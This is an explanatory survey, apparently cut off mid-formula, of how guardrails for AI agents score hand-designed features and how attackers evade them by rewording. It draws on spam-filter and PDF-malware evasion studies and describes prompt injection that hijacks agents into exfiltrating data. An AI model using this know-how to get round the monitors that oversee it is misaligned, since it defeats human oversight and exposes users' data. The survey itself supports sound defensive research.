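# Hand-designed features in AI agent guardrails, and attacks that change form but keep their meaning

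## What a guardrail sees and what an attacker can change

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A chatbot only returns text, whereas an agent can open files, search the web, run code or send mail, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when the task requires them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples of tools, and notes that users often state the goal in ordinary language.

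A tool's output goes back into the model as text, beside the user's request. Someone who controls a web page, email or document that the agent will read can therefore plant instructions there to try to redirect the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a January 2026 notice, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) warned that agents act autonomously in ways that affect real-world systems and may be susceptible to hijacking.

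A guardrail is a component outside the agent's own model that inspects inputs, installed files or actions and allows, restricts or blocks them. Many guardrails score what they inspect on hand-designed features, which are measurable properties chosen by a person, such as a listed phrase, a code pattern, the length of a message or the number of risky tool calls. An attacker may be able to evade these guardrails through a change of form, which means rewriting the attack to alter the measured features while keeping its harmful effect. How much room the attacker has to do this depends first on where the guardrail is placed.

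### Four places for a guardrail

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent that reads review sites and fetches booking data. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a review page, telling the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system that Meta uses in production, first scans the page with a text classifier and drops it if the classifier finds an injection. If the page gets through, a second component compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request and halts the run when the agent starts collecting the chat history instead of planning the trip.

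The text classifier works on incoming text, so it can act before the agent has read anything. But it has to classify the text without information about what the agent will do with it.

A guardrail can also inspect installed files, such as agent skills, before the agent first uses them. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to gain an ability. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes an inspector in which a language model reads the skill and judges it safe or unsafe. A safe skill goes on an allowlist, and later sessions reuse the verdict. Only a change to the content triggers a new inspection. This limits the work to one inspection per version, but a malicious skill that passes once stays approved until somebody edits it.

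A guardrail can also check each tool call the agent proposes before it runs. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a language model that receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call, the tool's declared schema and some notes on effects. It does not receive the agent's reasoning or the text of the skills the agent retrieved. It answers "allow" or "block". The run ends if the guard blocks a call, hits an error or times out.

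The fourth place is the trace, which records the tool calls in an agent's session, their arguments and their results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score each finished session once and pass suspicious sessions to an analyst. A detector in this position has the most evidence but is least able to intervene, because the actions have already happened.

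Some designs compromise between these positions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) rejects a check after every call because the delays would add up. It places its guardrail just before the agent's final reply, to judge the reply together with the tool calls that led to it. This gives the guardrail more context than a prompt filter has, but it runs too late to stop earlier actions, such as sending an email. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to audit completed sessions and to check actions before they run. It reports that, on the prompt injection benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the guard cut the mean success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' mean utility fell by 2.8 points.

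The position also determines how much of the detector's input the attacker writes. The attacker can write every word of a web page or skill. The agent writes tool calls, so the attacker shapes them only through the goal he plants. Traces contain both kinds of material. Abbasi and colleagues make this distinction for their own detectors. The attacker can directly change the length of a tool's returned text, since the planted text is part of it, but influences features such as the number of calls only through what the hijacked agent does next. One monitor in their study receives tool names and arguments but none of the returned text, so rewording the injection changes that monitor's input only if it makes the agent act differently.

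### From an object to a verdict

In all four positions a detector works in two stages. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, write the risk of a session at turn t as

r = f(g(S)),

where S is the session up to that turn, g turns it into a list of numbers, and f turns the numbers into a score. Their g produces five groups of features. Some concern the current prompt, such as its length or the presence of suspicious keywords. Others summarise the session so far, the tool that the agent proposes to use, the outside content in its context, and the pattern across turns, for example the share of the last three turns that called a high-risk tool. The system computes the score before a tool call runs and compares it with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the call goes ahead, and from the upper threshold on the system blocks it. In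 between, the system can disable privileged tools, ask for confirmation or hand the case to a stronger check.

The vocabulary for this comes from malware research. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two spaces. The problem space contains real objects such as programs, PDF files and images, and, for agents, also messages, skills and sessions. A feature map φ assigns each object z a vector of n numbers, x = φ(z), and the set of these vectors is the feature space. The classifier works only in the feature space, so it gives two objects with the same vector the same verdict, however much they differ in what φ leaves out.

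A feature vector does no harm by itself, so an attacker who knows which vector would pass must still build an object that produces it, and in software there is usually no way to invert φ. Editing the object can also change features that the attacker didn't mean to change. For example, adding one call to a program may require valid parameters and further imports, each of which can register as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and observe that they can raise or lower the score.

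The condition for evasion can now be put formally. Let h(φ(z)) be the score of an object z, and let the alarm sound when the score reaches a threshold θ. An attack z allows evasion if a second object z′ exists such that

h(φ(z)) ≥ θ,  h(φ(z′)) < θ,  and  effect(z′) = effect(z).

Most of the difficulty is in showing that z and z′ have the same effect. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat z and z′ as equivalent if they behave alike on every test in a suite. For malware, a typical test would check that the malicious function still works. They also require that the attacker can produce z′ with the available edits, that a human inspector finds it plausible, and that it survives any cleaning the defender applies before classification. Canonicalisation is one such cleaning step, and it undoes some changes of form by converting equivalent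 forms of an input into one standard form.

Two theorems in the same paper connect the spaces. By the first, evasion with a real object is possible only if some permitted change to the feature vector would bring the score below the threshold. A defender can check this condition without building an attack. By the second, evasion is guaranteed if such a change exists and the attacker can also produce every permitted change to the vector exactly, without side effects. Attackers of software seldom have that much control, but they may not need it. By a corollary, an attacker who has exact control over only some of the features can limit the search to those.

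### An invented example

When a guardrail checks for phrases on a list, an attacker can often control that feature exactly. Suppose a guardrail for an office agent adds up scores for three features: 2 for a phrase from a list of known injection wordings, 1.5 for a recipient outside the company, and 1 for more than three tool calls. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.

An attacker plants an instruction that contains a listed phrase, and the agent makes two tool calls to mail a confidential file to an outside address. The session scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the guardrail blocks it. The attacker then rewords the instruction to leave out the phrase. The agent makes the same two calls with the same file, but the session now scores 1.5, and the guardrail lets the file out.

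The engineer could lower the threshold to 1.5, which would catch the paraphrase but also flag every session in which anyone writes to an outsider. Adding a fourth feature, worth 3, for confidential data reaching an outside recipient would work better. Both versions of the attack would then trigger the alarm, with scores of 6.5 and 4.5, but so would a report that the finance department has authorised for the company's external auditor.

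| Session | Listed phrase (2) | Outside recipient (1.5) | More than three calls (1) | Score | Score with the fourth feature (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | yes | yes | no | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrased attack | no | yes | no | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Authorised report to the auditor | no | yes | no | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The fourth feature is harder for an attacker to remove than the phrase, because an attack that no longer sends the data out has failed. It may therefore be a conserved feature, meaning one that an attacker cannot remove without making the attack fail, but only if the detector recognises the data in whatever form they are sent.

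The paraphrased attack and the auditor's report in the table agree on all four features, so they have the same vector. Any classifier that uses only these features must flag both or pass both, whatever its weights. The two differ in authorisation, which none of the features measures. To distinguish them, the engineer would have to add a feature, such as whether the user asked for the report or whether the auditor's address is on an approved list.

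### Evasion and blindness

The paraphrase counts as evasion because the guardrail caught the plain version. By contrast, an instruction that makes the agent delete the user's files, with no listed phrase, no recipient and two tool calls, scores 0 in any wording. The detector is blind to this attack, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The two failures need different repairs, because a blind detector lacks a relevant feature, while an evaded one has a feature that stops working when the attack is reworded.

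It also matters for measurement, because a researcher who rewrites a set of attacks and counts all that pass will credit the rewriting with attacks that would have passed anyway. Pierazzi and colleagues avoid this in their experiment on Android malware by attacking each classifier only with apps it had caught unaltered. Their test set held 5,952 malicious apps. A standard classifier, a linear model over yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses, caught 5,330 of them. A hardened variant, built to spread its weights over more features, caught 4,108. They left the 1,844 apps that the hardened variant missed, 31% of the malicious apps, out of its count because those misses were due to blindness, not rewriting.

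The attack added material from harmless apps and removed nothing, so the malicious part stayed intact. For every app that their software could process without an error, the researchers produced a version that the classifier labeled harmless. This also held for the hardened variant, although they had to change more features. However, they assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, which is the worst case for the defender.

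### Designed features and learned representations

A learned representation is a numerical description of an input, based on properties that a model learned from data rather than properties a person listed. LlamaFirewall's text classifier, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned on harmless and malicious inputs, and nobody specified what each of its internal numbers should measure. Pierazzi and colleagues explicitly include such hidden mappings in their definition of a feature map, so the condition for evasion applies to them unchanged.

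Designed and learned features are sensitive to different changes of form. Deleting a listed phrase sets the designed feature that checks for it to zero. A model trained on many wordings of the same instruction may place a new paraphrase close to the old ones, so that the score hardly changes, but this depends on the training data and nobody can tell by inspecting the model. Learned feature maps are usually differentiable, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate which changes to the input would lower the score. Counts and yes-or-no checks have no gradient to use this way, but an attacker who obtains the list of designed features can see what to change. It is therefore hard to say in general which kind is more robust.

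Designed features can also be inaccurate even without an attack. One feature in the study by Abbasi and colleagues is the share of tool calls that write or change something, which the detector estimates by looking for fourteen keywords, such as "send" or "delete", in tool names. They compared this check with an AI assistant's list of the tools that change state. When the check flagged something, it was right 95.7% of the time, but it found only 44.0% of what it should have.

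Real systems mix the two kinds. Chennabasappa and colleagues combine a learned text classifier with hand-written rules that match patterns in program code, and with a language model that audits the agent's reasoning and actions. A single detector can also mix them. One of the detectors trained by Abbasi and colleagues is a recurrent neural network that learns from the order of the tool calls and takes ten hand-designed features as additional input. Yu and colleagues used only hand-designed features in their experiments, but they point out that a learned description of the session could replace the simple counters.

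### Measuring a detector when attacks are rare

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. All three depend on the threshold. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

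A classifier can rank attacks above harmless prompts well overall and still miss most attacks when its threshold allows few false alarms. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two generations of their text classifier on English prompts. The older one had an AUROC of 0.987, and the larger version of the newer one had 0.98. When they set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the older classifier caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one caught 97.5%.

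Precision depends on something else again, the share of attacks in the traffic. With a share π, a recall R and a false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Abbasi and colleagues calculate the precision of a simple detector when attacks are rare. The detector uses the ten designed features and a record of which tools an agent called. On AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would on average catch 15.4 of the 20 attacks and flag 188.2 of the 980 harmless sessions. Its precision would be 15.4 / 203.6, or 0.076, with about twelve false alarms for every attack caught. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, the precision would drop to 0.004.

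On a balanced test, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the formula gives the same detector a precision of 0.80. Published evaluations tend to resemble this balanced case. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. At a 2% attack rate and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.2% to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be real.

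The result of this calculation also depends on which harmless sessions are included. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 against ordinary sessions alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. Precision would probably be closer to the lower figure in an office whose agents mail a lot of authorised reports to auditors.

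## Spam filters and the first mathematical model of the game

People who filtered email had to weigh missed attacks against false alarms long before anyone built an AI agent. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* describes early filters as relying mostly on hand-written pattern rules, tuned by hand to each user's mail. From 1998 on, researchers trained statistical models on labelled mail instead. Engineers still chose words as the features, but how much each word counted was learned from the data.

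### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other within each class. The evidence from different words then multiplies, and after taking logarithms it adds:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)],

where xᵢ records whether word i occurs in the message. Words that are commoner in spam push the score up, and words that are commoner in legitimate mail pull it down.

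The threshold depends on how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to deliver spam. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* describes a user for whom losing one legitimate message is as bad as receiving 999 spam messages. The filter should then block a message only if the odds of spam exceed 999 to 1, a score of about 6.9 in natural logarithms. If losing a legitimate message is only nine times as bad as receiving a spam message, the threshold falls to about 2.2.

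Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 1.0 or above, and an advertisement scores 3.0. The spammer adds innocent words that contribute −0.4 each because they are about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Five such words lower the score to 1.0, and the filter still blocks the message. A sixth lowers it to 0.6, and the message gets through with its sales pitch and link unchanged. This meets the condition for evasion from the previous section, and the spammer didn't have to remove any suspicious words. The filter is vulnerable because it adds the word scores together, so enough innocent words can offset any number of suspicious ones.

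### Two players with costs and payoffs

Spammers were already padding their messages in this way when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game between a filter operator and a spammer. The operator gains or loses utility with each verdict and may lose some by measuring a feature, although in email that loss is negligible. The spammer loses utility for each feature he changes and gains some for each spam message that gets through.

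In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word he added, so he could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The operator gained 1 point for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each spam message delivered, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the run.

The spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets the message through:

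minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), subject to the filter passing x′,

where Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. He makes the change only if the total is less than what delivery would earn him. In general this is as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science, but Dalvi and colleagues solve it quickly by rounding the scores. When every word costs the same, the spammer simply adds the most innocent words first. In the invented example he pays 6 to gain 20.

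The operator's best reply is to work backwards from the message that arrives. Write A(x) for what the spammer sends in place of his original message x. The probability of seeing message x′ from a spammer is then

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′.

The padded advertisement scores 0.6, but removing any one of the six added words would bring it back to 1.0, where the filter blocks it. This is always true of the lowest-cost disguise, because a spammer who minimises his costs adds no unnecessary words. The new filter therefore adds the probability of the original advertisement to the evidence that the padded one is spam, and may block the padded one even though its words look innocent on balance.

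Under the formula, a spammer who plays optimally would never send the plain advertisement, because six words would have been enough to get it past the filter. The filter therefore gives the plain version a spam probability of zero and lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues point out a benefit, which is that some legitimate messages that resemble spam now arrive. But the filter would also deliver mail from a spammer who didn't disguise it.

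This follows from strong assumptions about what each side knows. Both players know the filter's weights and each other's costs and payoffs. The spammer believes he faces the ordinary filter, and the operator believes the spammer plays his best strategy against that filter. Nobody has tampered with the training mail, and the cost of changing a feature in two steps is never lower than the cost of changing it in one. Dalvi and colleagues concede that players seldom know so much, but think rough guesses are plausible. They solve one move for each side instead of looking for an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching strategy alone, because computing one is generally intractable.

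They tested the two filters on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Spammer's change | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, each at the same cost | 481 | 93 |
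| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms in place of existing words | 408 | 164 |

Added words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the adversary-aware filter recovered everything the attack had gained. It blocked at most one legitimate message in any of the three attacks. However, the spammer behaved exactly as the filter's design assumed. The filter also recovered less when the spammer substituted synonyms, the change closest to paraphrasing an instruction for an agent.

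### An attacker who has to experiment

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter's weights. They studied a spammer who can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. They proved that this is enough to evade any filter that adds up yes-or-no features, if every change to the message is equally undesirable to the spammer. He can then find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features. He doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, which would be much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method always works.

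In practice the disguises were better than the proof guarantees, but finding them took many tests. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and let the simulated spammer use 23,000 dictionary words. The median run took 261,000 test messages and changed 23 words, while the worst took almost 6.5 million tests. When the spammer used only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 25,000 tests, but the disguise grew to 34 words. No disguise changed more than one and a half times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude runs in which the method never got started, which made up 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes.

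A spammer sending many messages would rather have one list of innocent words that works for all of them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how long such a list must be to get half of the blocked spam through. They used the same Hotmail data and tested two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy also adds up weighted words, but its weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters' thresholds so that 10% of legitimate mail was lost, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

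| What the spammer had | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public word statistics only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Test messages, to find any innocent words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Test messages, to find the most innocent words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them that the filters counted them as evidence of spam. Informed choices of words worked well, especially against the maximum entropy filter. That filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed only a few. Lowd and Meek retrained it to prefer smaller weights. Attacks then took 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable to them than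 naive Bayes.

### Who moves last

In this game the operator has to commit to a filter before the spammer chooses his message. The spammer can test a draft against the filter and send the campaign only if the draft gets through, so he has the last move until the operator retrains it.

The number of test messages worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek estimate that a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 to find a word list that gets ten million emails through, but that even 10,000 may be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. The filter's operator has to pay for new labels and retraining, and may also lose legitimate mail. When spammers use ordinary words, a filter that learns from their messages starts to treat those words as signs of spam in everyone's mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses data in which a poisoned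 filter became more likely to classify messages as spam and so blocked more legitimate ones. One remedy it reports is to give less weight to common words, which any attacker can guess, and more weight to words specific to one user's correspondence.

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When the spammer padded spam with words from a list of 1,000 strongly innocent words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before, and maximum entropy blocked almost none. The researchers then retrained both filters with 5,000 recent messages, including padded spam, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test messages used the same word lists as the retraining messages, so the experiment measured recovery from a known list. Lowd and Meek write that they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster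 than spammers can find new words.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of the game. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the filter's latest verdicts and used it to choose how to pad his messages, and the operator responded. The adversary-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the operator's payoff never settled and kept alternating between two values. In the invented example, retraining turns the six innocent words into signs of spam, so the spammer switches to six others. Once the first six have disappeared from spam, they look innocent again and he can reuse them. The cycle was so regular partly because each model learned only from the latest round. Keeping older attacks in the training data would probably slow the cycle, but also make the filter treat more ordinary words as signs of spam.

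### What filters use besides words

Even so, email stayed usable. *Let Your CyberAlter Ego Share Information and Manage Spam*, written in the same period, cites an estimate that spam made up 68% of worldwide email traffic. It describes content-scoring filters and collaborative filters, which let users benefit from each other's reports, as the most effective and most widely deployed. A report comes too late to help the person who makes it, but it can protect other recipients of the same bulk mailing, however the spammer worded it.

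Filters also use information about the sender. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) mentions SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards that help a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it claims. Lee (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, lists sender information, web addresses and headers among the features in use, along with the text's content and style. Spammers can pass the authentication checks by registering their own domains, but a new domain has no reputation, and a sudden large volume of mail from it stands out.

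Bulk spam is profitable only if a great many copies arrive, so volume is nearly a conserved feature. This doesn't hold for targeted phishing, where a single message to the right employee may be enough.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, give an idea of how much headers matter. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase old spam and sent it through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in its default configuration. They counted only messages the filter had caught before rewriting. When the messages kept most of their original headers, 9.4% of 1,135 rewritten messages got through. With minimal headers, 73.7% of 137 did. The second sample is small because most of the spam with minimal headers had passed the filter even before rewriting. Replacing listed spam words one by one got at most 0.4% of messages through.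 Rewriting with GPT-3.5 cost only 0.17 cents per message. However, the corpus was almost 20 years old, and a well-tuned filter might do better.

### Newer filters and rewritten messages

More recent measurements also show that rewriting hurts many filters, though by widely varying amounts. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced the detection accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten phishing detectors on messages written by people and by language models. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written messages. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78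 to 0.53. The human-written and machine-written messages came from different collections, so other differences between the collections may explain part of the drop.

A second comparison avoids this problem because Chen and colleagues applied different rewriting methods to the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.46 when a language model rewrote the text more freely. The score of ScamLLM, another academic detector, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. But SpamAssassin's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42, so a rewrite that gets past one filter can make a message easier for another to catch. Chen and colleagues note that they tested text detectors, without the other signals a mail provider has.

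They also compared the freely rewritten messages that two of the best detectors missed with those the detectors caught. Wording about logins or accounts was 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages, and explicit urgency was about 15 points less common. Direct instructions to visit a page were about equally common in both groups. The rewriting had removed typical phishing language but kept the request, which the attack needs in some form. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that detectors model the requested action and the intent behind it.

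Learned representations don't guarantee robustness. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 and BERT as spam filters and found that they worked well but remained susceptible to deliberately modified messages. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a more encouraging earlier study, in which a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by language models. This is good evidence that a detector can generalise to a new style of writing, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a spammer who tests drafts against it, because the test emails weren't revised in response to its verdicts.

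## PDF malware detectors and the features an attack cannot drop

A malicious PDF typically exploits a bug in a PDF reader, often through embedded JavaScript, to run code on the victim's computer. A careless edit can break the exploit, so an attacker can't alter the file as freely as a spammer can reword a message meant for a person. Researchers can check whether an altered attack still works by opening the file and watching what happens.

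### What the detectors measured

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, with an index of their locations. The objects refer to one another and form a tree-like structure with the document's root at the top.

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, describe PDFrate, a detector that Smutz and Stavrou built in 2012. Its designers defined 202 features by hand, including file size, the length of the author's name, counts of pages, fonts and script keywords, and the positions of certain objects. PDFrate searches the raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing the file, which is fast but can miss compressed content. A thousand decision trees then classify the file, and its score is the share of trees that label it malicious.

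Šrndić and Laskov had built their own detector, Hidost, in 2013. Each of its features records whether the file has an object at a particular path from the root, for example a script that runs when the document opens. They chose this type of feature themselves but used data to select the specific paths, keeping the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 of 658,763 files.

In ordinary tests, PDFrate had an accuracy of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, while Hidost had an accuracy of 99.8% and a false-positive rate of less than 0.06%, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Hidost's designers also attacked their own detector with the strongest imitation of harmless files they could think of, which raised the number of files it missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

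The features worked because malware writers and ordinary document writers produce different files. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) report in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that most malicious files in PDFrate's training data had no fonts, because the exploit needs no text and the malware writers hadn't bothered to add any, while almost every real document has text. Hand-made malware also often lacks the metadata that ordinary software writes into a document automatically. The absence of fonts is good evidence of malware only while attackers have no reason to add one, since they can do so without affecting the exploit.

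### A test against the live PDFrate service

For their 2014 study, Šrndić and Laskov drew 100 malicious files at random from a public collection. PDFrate's designers had used the same collection to train it, which made the test harder for the attacker. PDFrate gave 97 of the unmodified files a score of 100%. The researchers knew the definitions of 135 features. They could set 35 of these freely and increase another 33.

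Two attacks on PDFrate each worked out a target feature vector and then built a file to approximate it. The first imitated harmless documents. For each malicious file, it tried 30 harmless ones as models, compared the results on a local detector and sent only the best to PDFrate. The second trained a substitute detector and followed the gradient of its score. Side effects made the targets harder to match, as the distinction between problem space and feature space would suggest. For one file, the gradient method's target vector included a negative file size.

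Attacks using these approximations lowered the median score to between 28% and 42% with imitation, and to between 29% and 34% with the gradient method, depending on what the attacker knew. In five of the six set-ups, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. Extra knowledge helped surprisingly little. An attacker who knew only the features, and trained a different type of classifier on their own data, lowered the median to about 34%, compared with 28% for one who also had PDFrate's training data and algorithm.

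However, the attack depended on a difference between PDFrate and PDF readers. PDFrate scanned the whole file, while a reader follows the index to the objects it needs and ignores everything else. The researchers added material that only the detector would process, which left the exploit untouched. They concede that anyone who knows what to look for could trivially detect this. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a detector that reads files differently from PDF readers, but weaker evidence about how well the same features would work if a proper parser extracted them.

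Smutz and Stavrou had proposed defending against imitation by altering some of the malicious training files in the way they expected an attacker to. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked when the attack was the expected one. When they trained the detector on one kind of imitation and attacked it with another, it recognised fewer than 10% of the altered files. Lowd and Meek did not test their retrained spam filters against a different kind of attack from the one used in retraining.

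### An automated search with a working attack at the end

Xu and colleagues used a program that makes random changes to the objects in a malicious PDF to evade a detector, using parts of harmless documents as material. The attack does not rely on a difference in parsing. The simulated attacker can submit files and see their scores, and has a rough idea of which kinds of features the detector uses. The program submits each version to the detector and also opens it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a real PDF reader. The attack still works if the file makes the same network requests as the original. The program discards broken versions, makes further changes to the promising ones, and reuses successful sequences of changes on other files.

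The researchers started with 10,980 malicious files but could use only the 1,414 that showed network activity in the sandbox, and 1,384 of those remained after software unpacked and rebuilt them. PDFrate caught 1,378 of these, while Hidost caught only 502. The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors caught, so files that a detector already missed were not counted as evasions. Hidost missed 882 of the 1,384 files, or 64%, before anyone tried to evade it, which is a poor result for a detector with a reported accuracy of 99.8%.

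The search succeeded on every file:

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Files that evaded the detector | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Working altered versions found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average search time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Files with versions that also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

The attack ran on one desktop computer for just under six days against PDFrate and about two days against Hidost, and most of that time was spent running the sandbox. The last row of the table reflects the difference in features. Changing the structure enough to evade Hidost also changed PDFrate's counts, but the changes that evaded PDFrate hardly affected Hidost's paths.

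Inserting a single page was enough to get 155 of the files past PDFrate. In another case, added pages raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43. More surprisingly, the count of JavaScript keywords fell in 10,728 of the altered versions, although the malicious behaviour was intact. PDFrate counted a label that the PDF reader didn't need in order to run the script. A feature can therefore appear to measure the harmful part of a file and still be easy to remove.

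The result for Hidost needs a correction. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found an error in Xu and colleagues' software that made it score Hidost on the wrong feature vectors. The error may also have contributed to the 882 misses. With it fixed, still only 16 of 100 test files resisted the search. A revised version of Hidost, which merges similar paths into 961 features to make evasion harder, did worse, with only 2 of the 100 files resisting.

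Xu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker sees exact scores and that the operator doesn't react to thousands of test submissions. They expected that hiding the scores would make their search much harder. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a method for attackers who see only the detector's verdicts. The method counts the changes needed to alter the verdict and the changes needed to break the attack, and uses these counts in place of the score. The paper's experiments use the same 500 files.

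### Finding the features that an attack needs

Xu and colleagues suspected that all the features of both detectors were fragile. Tong and colleagues searched the binary features for exceptions, which they call conserved features.

Their procedure for Hidost's paths starts from a working malicious file. It deletes the objects at one path, rebuilds the file and runs it in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour persists, the attack didn't need that path. Otherwise, the procedure puts an object from a harmless file at that path and runs the file again. If the attack still fails, the path is conserved for this file.

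Different malicious files need different objects, so the procedure pools the conserved paths of all the files. It then removes a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if the number of files that don't need it is at least three times the number that do. For example, a path that 10 files need would be removed if at least 30 files don't need it.

This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for the original Hidost and 7 out of 961 for the revised one. The researchers also made a version of PDFrate that records only whether each of its 135 documented features is zero, and found 4 conserved features for it. The lists contain paths to embedded scripts and to the action that runs when the document opens. They also contain the path to the document's pages, which an attack needs but which barely helps to recognise one, because harmless files have it too.

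Ordinary statistical feature selection doesn't find these features, because it selects features that differ between malicious and harmless files. When Tong and colleagues used it to pick 8 features for the original Hidost, only 3 of them were conserved. To include all 8 conserved features, the method had to keep 510 features.

### Training around them

Tong and colleagues then used the conserved features to improve retraining. In each round they generated attacks on the current detector, added them to the training data and trained again, until they found no new attacks or reached a fixed number of rounds. They compared different ways of generating the attacks.

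The most realistic way was to run Xu and colleagues' search on 40 malicious files and use the working files it produced. This is slow because of the sandbox. It is much quicker to simulate the attack in feature space, by looking for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²,

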